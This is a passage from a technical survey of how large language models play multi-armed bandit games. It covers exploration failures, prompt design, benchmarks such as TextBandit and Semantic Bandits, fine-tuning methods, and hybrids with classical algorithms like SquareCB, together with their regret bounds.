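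The estimates also helped on an ordinary stochastic bandit from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, with five arms and 100 rounds. The share of runs in which GPT-4o never played the best arm in the second half of the game fell from 20% to zero. The median reward with the estimates was 0.475, still below UCB's 0.55. The program computes the estimates, so these experiments do not show that the model can handle bandit feedback by itself.

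The same device would work for the layer that Park and Ozdaglar analyse. Smoothed fictitious play on estimated losses is EXP3, the classical algorithm for adversarial bandits. For losses between 0 and 1 and a step size $k$, its regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{k}+\frac{kKT}{2}.$$

With $k=c/\sqrt T$, this bound is of order $\sqrt T$ for any constant $c$, so a step size learned under full information would still give sublinear regret. The trained network's $k$ of 0.45 at 20 rounds corresponds to $c\approx2$. With that $c$, the bound for three arms and 10,000 rounds is about 355, compared with 257 for the best step size. This calculation assumes that the layer follows the rule exactly and that $c$ stays the same at longer horizons. Park and Ozdaglar list training with bandit feedback among the open problems.

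## Large language models as bandit players

Most of the transformers discussed so far learned from bandit games. A large language model learns from text, and a program can have it play a bandit by sending a prompt with a description of the game, the rounds so far and a request for the next arm. The weights stay fixed during play, as before, but nobody has chosen a training prior over bandits. The model's prior comes from whatever its training text contained about slot machines, advertising and the words that name the arms.

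### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested three language models on a five-armed bandit over 100 rounds. The best arm gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the other four did so 40% of the time. The prompt presented the arms as buttons or advertisements, and it either hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation or stayed neutral. It showed the history as a list of rounds or as each arm's pull count and average reward. The model had to name one arm or give a probability for each, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. Combining these five choices gives 32 prompts.

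GPT-4 was slow and expensive to query, so its tests covered ten representative setups, with ten games each. Only one setup led it to explore adequately. That setup used buttons, the hint, the summarised history and step-by-step reasoning, with a reminder to reason at the end of the prompt and no randomness in the model's output. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse and had no successful setup.

The failures took two forms. In a suffix failure, the model never plays the best arm again after some early rounds. In a uniform-like failure, it keeps playing all the arms almost equally often. For suffix failures, the table reports the share of games in which the best arm is never played in the second half. For evenness, it reports five times the share of rounds that go to the least-played arm, a value that equals 1 when play is perfectly even. The last column rescales the median reward so that 0 means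 always playing a worse arm and 1 means always playing the best one.

| Player | Suffix failures | Evenness | Plays the arm with the highest average | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.60 |
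| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, the successful setup | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 0.47 |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt earned more reward than both UCB and Thompson sampling, although it stopped choosing the best arm for good in half of its games. In many of the other games it settled on the best arm almost immediately and lost no reward to exploration, and 100 rounds were too few for the losses in the failed games to outweigh this advantage. When the researchers extended this setup to 500 rounds, over 60% of the games had suffix failures and the reward fell well below that of the classical rules.

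Reward is also very noisy at this scale. Luck alone gives the average reward of a 100-round game a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the best arm's mean reward is only 0.2 above the others'. On the rescaled column, the standard deviation is about 0.25 for one game and about 0.1 for the median of ten, so ten games are too few to distinguish Thompson sampling's 0.47 from UCB's 0.55. A suffix failure is much easier to detect, and a longer game does not fix it, because a model that never plays an arm gets no new evidence about it. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to improve a language model's exploration without training, still reports suffix failures alongside regret.

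Ten games give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. A setup with a true failure rate of 26% would get through ten games without a failure about one time in 20.

### What a summary of the history does

The summary contains the sufficient statistic that UCB1 and Thompson sampling use, so the model does not have to count. Adding only the summary to the basic prompt did not help. GPT-4 played the arm with the highest average 99% of the time and abandoned the best arm in 60% of the games. Adding the hint and step-by-step reasoning lowered the failure rate to 30%, and also adding the reminder to reason lowered it to zero.

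To isolate the summary's effect, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the successful setup and a copy that used the raw history instead, each for 40 games of 200 rounds. Suffix failures occurred in one game with the summary (3%) and five without it (12%). If the two prompts were equally good, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in five. The median reward, however, was higher without the summary, at 0.65 compared with 0.54.

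Another experiment tested whether the models explored too little or too much by giving them fixed 30-round histories and asking for a single choice. The results depended heavily on which policy had generated the history. Even UCB chose the least-played arm 46% of the time after random play but only 9% after its own play.

### Exploitation and exploration tested apart

A model might abandon the best arm because it misreads the history or because it doesn't test uncertain arms. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tests these two abilities separately. In its exploitation puzzle, the model reads a raw history of five arms, each pulled equally often, and has to name the arm with the highest average reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse as the history grew longer and as the two best averages moved closer together. GPT-5-mini answered every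 puzzle correctly.

This partly explains the failures of 2024, though it does not apply to later models. The puzzle tests a skill that a good bandit player needs, but the player must also explore, because always choosing the arm with the highest average is the greedy strategy, which has linear regret.

The models were much worse at exploitation when the best arm depended on a context. In the numerical version of this puzzle, the prompt shows some numbers on a screen before each choice, and each button's average payoff is a linear function of those numbers. With two numbers and two buttons, the GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but all did worse than an ordinary linear regression. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-5.2 when it could run Python code, but the experiment then cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and five minutes without code.

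In contextual bandits, every round may have a different context, so pull counts and averages can't summarize the history. Harris and Slivkins gave GPT-4o only the past rounds most similar to the current one, or averages over clusters of similar rounds. With contexts of five numbers, five buttons and 1,000 rounds, the best of these methods chose the right button about 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but did clearly worse than regression. When contexts and actions were described in words and rewards were nonlinear, regression was right 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o again did worse.

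Language models were more useful for exploring. When the set of possible actions is huge, such as every possible title for a scientific paper, no algorithm can try them all. Harris and Slivkins used a language model to suggest a small set of candidates and a standard bandit algorithm to choose among them. On film recommendations, paper titles and answers to open-ended philosophical questions, the suggestions did far better than baselines without a language model.

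This arrangement keeps part of the classical guarantee. If $\mu^*$ is the best mean reward over all actions and $\mu_C$ the best among the candidates, the regret over $T$ rounds is

$$T(\mu^*-\mu_C) + \text{regret of the bandit algorithm on the candidates}.$$

The algorithm's theorem bounds the second term, but the first depends entirely on the model. If the model's best suggestion is 0.05 worse than the best action, that gap adds 500 to the regret over 10,000 rounds, and further play among the same candidates cannot reduce it.

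### Rewards reported in words

*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) removes numbers from the prompt and tells the model only whether each pull earned a token. Four small open models played 500 games of 25 rounds each, with one slot machine that paid out 30% of the time and another that paid out 65%. Qwen3-4B chose the better machine in 89.2% of rounds, compared with 51.1% for Thompson sampling and between 25% and 38% for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-2.

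These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that Qwen3-4B learned better than the classical algorithms. Random play scored 31.8%, but on two machines it should score 50%. The benchmark includes games with two to five machines, and random play would score 32.1% averaged equally across those sizes, so the baselines may have played a different mix of games than Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's total reward of 11,150 is also too high for a machine that pays out 65% of the time, which would yield about 8,125 tokens in 12,500 pulls. The reported total is 89.2% of 12,500, so it seems to be the number of pulls of the better machine.

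Even a learner that knew the two payout rates, but not which machine had which, would play the better machine in about 85% of 25 rounds. In the setup as described, the better machine is always number 2. A model biased toward answering "2" would therefore score very well without learning anything, and one biased toward "1" would score below 50%, as the other three did. Shuffling the machines between games would have distinguished learning from such a bias.

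### Measurements from 2026

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, shuffled the arms and varied their names. They tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B with a version of the best prompt from 2024, which gives each arm's average reward. They ran ten games per condition, with three arms whose mean rewards were 75, 50 and 25. The arms had either random six-character names or the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which were assigned correctly or with the names of the best and worst arms swapped.

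The table gives regret as a fraction of the largest possible regret, for rewards without noise. The ranges cover three settings, in which the prompt described a bandit, a farm or a clothing shop.

| Player | Random names | Rank names, correct | Rank names, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
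| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the arms had random names, Gemini and Qwen3 matched UCB1. When the names were misleading, Qwen3 and OLMo came close to the worst possible result, and OLMo reached it in one setting by playing the arm called "Highest" throughout. The rank names had little effect on Gemini, but its regret rose to 0.56 in the clothing shop, where the names described garments and the prompt described the customer, when the sensible choice had the lowest reward.

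As in the earlier two-armed example with a rare good arm, relying on an expectation that is usually right gives low regret on average but linear regret when the expectation is wrong. Arm names are informative in most applications, so ignoring them would be a poor general policy. The model failed because it never checked whether the names were right, and pulling each of the other two arms once would have exposed the swap.

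The game is a fairly easy test of exploration. Without noise, a player that tries each arm once and then repeats the best has nothing more to learn. In a ten-round game this gives a regret of exactly 0.15, the same as UCB1's, because the two inferior pulls lose 25 and 50 out of a worst possible total loss of 500. Matching UCB1 here shows that a model will try every arm, which GPT-4 with the basic prompt could not be relied on to keep doing in 2024. It is little evidence of how a model handles noisy rewards over hundreds of rounds. Austin and colleagues also ran conditions with noise as a robustness check, and they call the number of games a major limitation.

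They also found that the models explored much more when the arms had mean rewards of −25, −50 and −75 than when the means were 75, 50 and 25, although the gaps between arms are the same and UCB1 would behave identically. In a separate test, they fixed the model's first choice and the reward it received, then recorded whether the model switched. For Qwen3 and OLMo, the chance of switching jumped when the reward fell below zero. The models seem to treat any positive reward as good, so they stay with the arm that produced it.

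A warning in the prompt that names may mislead raised exploration slightly, and the warning plus an instruction to explore raised it a lot. Both prompts usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when the names were helpful.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tests GPT-5 and two other language models on a related problem, in which a model repeatedly chooses which of two other agents should get a task. UCB's choices spread smoothly around the allocation that suits the agents' success rates. Over 50 choices, the language models usually picked a given agent either almost never or almost always. GPT-5 explored more than the other two but still often settled on one agent early. Settling early adds little regret when the agents are about equally good, so these counts are clearer evidence of too little exploration than of high regret.

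In July 2026 Park and Ozdaglar wrote that regret minimisation and exploration remain unsolved for current language models, but the evaluations they cite date from 2024 and 2025. In newer experiments, models can read a plain bandit history without error, and some match UCB1 on a short, clean problem with meaningless names, but they can still commit too early, especially when the wording suggests an answer. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026 on a long, noisy bandit.

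### Fine-tuning on good decisions

Further training could supply the exploration that a language model lacks. The most direct method is to fine-tune the model on recorded games of a good player. Allen Nie and colleagues did this in 2024 with the runs of a bandit algorithm, which is algorithm distillation starting from a pretrained model. This method needs a known expert, and it teaches the model the expert's choices without any reasoning. Thomas Schmied and colleagues later used reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning, and also trained it to imitate written reasoning that follows the UCB calculation.

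Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, fine-tuned an open model on trajectories from optimal policies. Unlike in bandits, the actions in their tasks change the state of the environment, which the model may observe only partly. Fine-tuning roughly halved the gap to the optimal reward in the fully observed tasks with long horizons.

That gain comes from imitation rather than exploration. Before each test, the prompt includes several trajectories of the optimal policy for the same task. In bandit terms, the history comes from a player who always pulls the best arm, so the model only needs to copy that player. This approach is useful where expert records exist, as in medicine, but it does not teach the model how to choose arms when it starts from an empty history.

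The accompanying theorem covers a single attention layer without softmax, which learns to predict the value of each action. With $d$ features, $M$ examples in the prompt and $N$ in each training sequence, and features of unit variance, its average squared error is at most

$$\frac{(d+1)\,d}{M}+\frac{(1+d)^2\,d}{N^2}.$$

With five features and 100 examples of each kind, this is 0.3 plus 0.018. Longer prompts reduce only the first term. Turning the prediction error into a bound on lost reward relies on the assumption that the error stays under control in the situations the policy itself produces. This assumption plays the same role as the distribution ratio in the imitation bounds.

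### Learning from one's own low-regret games

Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, do without an expert. The regret loss that Park and colleagues used on small transformers requires differentiating the regret with respect to the network's output. A language model produces sampled text, so the new method uses regret only to select training examples:

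1. Write a scenario in words, such as a company choosing among three kinds of advertising, and draw the rewards separately.
2. Let the model play the scenario several times, with randomness in its output, and keep all its written reasoning.
3. Compute the regret of each game, which is possible because the trainer knows the rewards, and keep the games with the lowest regret.
4. Fine-tune the model to reproduce the text of those games, then repeat with the updated model.

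Most training games had three arms and 25 rounds. The researchers tested games with more rounds or arms, other reward distributions, and scenarios written by a different language model. The table shows the growth exponent from the regression test and the largest regret in any test game. The classical rule is UCB for fixed rewards and Rexp3, an adversarial bandit algorithm with restarts, for drifting rewards.

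| Model and test | Exponent, before and after | Largest regret, before and after | Classical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it, new reward distribution, 50 rounds | 0.76, 0.68 | 195, 172 | 0.61, 41 |
| Qwen3-8B, new reward distribution, 100 rounds | 0.69, 0.59 | 228, 187 | 0.58, 55 |
| GPT-4o mini, 100 rounds | 0.73, 0.70 | 173, 144 | 0.81, 227 |
| GPT-4o mini, drifting rewards, new wording, 50 rounds | 0.88, 0.86 | 278, 205 | 0.89, 214 |
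| GPT-4o mini, drifting rewards, 100 rounds | 0.96, 0.91 | 428, 370 | 0.86, 403 |
| GPT-4o mini, drifting rewards, five arms, 100 rounds | 0.90, 0.89 | 454, 419 | 0.88, 561 |

Every row improves, and the gains carry over to games four times as long as those in training, but most of them are small. For the three tests with fixed rewards, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests comparing the distributions of final regret before and after training gave p-values of 0.28, 0.28 and 0.089, none of which is significant at the usual 5% level. Exponents below 1 over such short games are also compatible with linear regret, as the earlier example of $0.1t+\sqrt t$ showed. UCB's poor result in the third row may come from its bonus, which in the standard form assumes rewards between 0 and 1, while the rewards in these scenarios run up to 10.

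Training most clearly changed how GPT-4o mini played. Before training, it chose all the arms at similar rates, which is the uniform-like failure. Afterward, it spread its choices early and concentrated them later. When rewards drifted, the share of games in which it missed the best arm at the very end fell from 32% to 18% with five arms but rose from 18% to 22% with three.

Selecting games by their regret pushes a model towards exploitation, which GPT-4o mini needed, but it also favours lucky games. Suppose a model picks one of three arms at random and never switches. If it plays a scenario ten times, there is a 98% chance that at least one game starts with the best arm, and that game has zero regret and enters the training set. The model then trains on games in which its first pick was nearly always right. These histories again leak the answer, and a perfect learner would learn from them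 to trust its first guess. Models that already explore produce less extreme selections, and the experiments show no such collapse.

The problem does not arise with full information, because the rewards the model sees do not depend on its choices. The paper's theorem covers this case for an attention layer like the one that learned FTRL from the regret loss. With unlimited games per scenario, the model always plays the best fixed policy in hindsight in the selected game. The weights that imitate this policy most closely again give FTRL, with a step size of the same order. The theorem does not extend to bandit feedback or to a language model.

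The rewards in training do not depend on the wording of the scenario, so the method might also weaken the trust in names that Austin and colleagues found, though neither paper tests this.

### Classical algorithms that call a language model

Another approach uses a classical bandit algorithm to make the decisions and gives the language model a smaller role. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews over 100 papers that combine the two, including many in which a bandit algorithm manages a language model, for example by choosing its prompts or tools. In bandit play, the natural role for a language model is to predict rewards, since language models are better at predicting from examples than at planning exploration.

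*Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two such hybrids. In both, the prompt lists the features and rewards of past pulls, and the model predicts a value for each arm in turn. TS-LLM plays the arm with the highest predicted reward. It explores through the randomness of the model's output, which the program reduces over time by lowering the temperature. RO-LLM turns the randomness off and passes the predictions to SquareCB, an algorithm by Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin that does the exploring.

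SquareCB works with losses. If $\hat\ell_a$ is the predicted loss of arm $a$ and $b$ is the arm with the lowest prediction, every other arm gets probability

$$p_a=\frac{1}{K+\gamma(\hat\ell_a-\hat\ell_b)},$$

and $b$ gets the rest. In the running example, the posterior means of 0.72 and 0.50 correspond to losses of 0.28 and 0.50, and with $\gamma=20$ the algorithm plays arm B about 16% of the time.

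The regret guarantee depends only on how accurate the predictions are. For this choice of probabilities, the expected regret in a round is at most $2K/\gamma$ plus $\gamma/4$ times the expected squared error of the prediction for the arm played. If those squared errors add up to $E$ over the game and $\gamma$ suits $E$, then

$$\text{regret}\le\sqrt{2KTE}.$$

The regret bound is the same whether a regression or a language model made the predictions. With 10 arms and 1,000 rounds, predictions that are typically off by 0.1 give $E=10$ and a bound of about 450, while an error of 0.02 gives a bound of about 90. If the error stays at a constant $\epsilon$, the bound is $\epsilon T\sqrt{2K}$, which is linear in $T$, so the hybrid keeps SquareCB's sublinear regret bound only if the language model's predictions keep improving as the history grows. The results of Harris and Slivkins make that doubtful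 for numerical problems with many features. However, SquareCB keeps giving every arm some probability, so a misleading arm name cannot stop it from trying the others.

TS-LLM has no comparable guarantee. A language model's prediction is closer to a draw of the next noisy reward than to a draw of the arm's mean, so TS-LLM resembles Cai and colleagues' single-draw variant, which had linear regret. Lowering the temperature removes the noise, but the schedule is fixed regardless of how much evidence each arm has, and the rule is greedy at temperature zero.

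In experiments, mostly with GPT-3.5, both hybrids had lower regret than asking the language model to choose an arm directly. On bandits built from text data, asking for an arm directly worked about as well as TS-LLM when the arms had meaningful descriptions, but much worse when they had none.

### Guarantees for a language model alone

No theorem bounds the regret of a language model that chooses arms by itself. The imitation bounds apply to a network that maximizes likelihood on games drawn from a known prior, and a model trained on text does not meet that condition. The theorems on fine-tuned and post-trained models cover only single attention layers. Whether a given language model has sublinear regret is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence is limited by the length and number of games played.

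As with the trained networks, a small sample can miss the rare games in which the model gives up on the best arm for good. To show with 95% confidence that such failures occur in less than 1% of games, an experimenter needs about 300 games without one. The experiments on GPT-4 used 10 to 40 games per setup, and those on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B used 10.

A language model that can run code can get a regret guarantee more simply by writing UCB1, which takes only a few lines, and playing whatever arm the program returns. UCB1's regret bound then applies without any assumption about the network.
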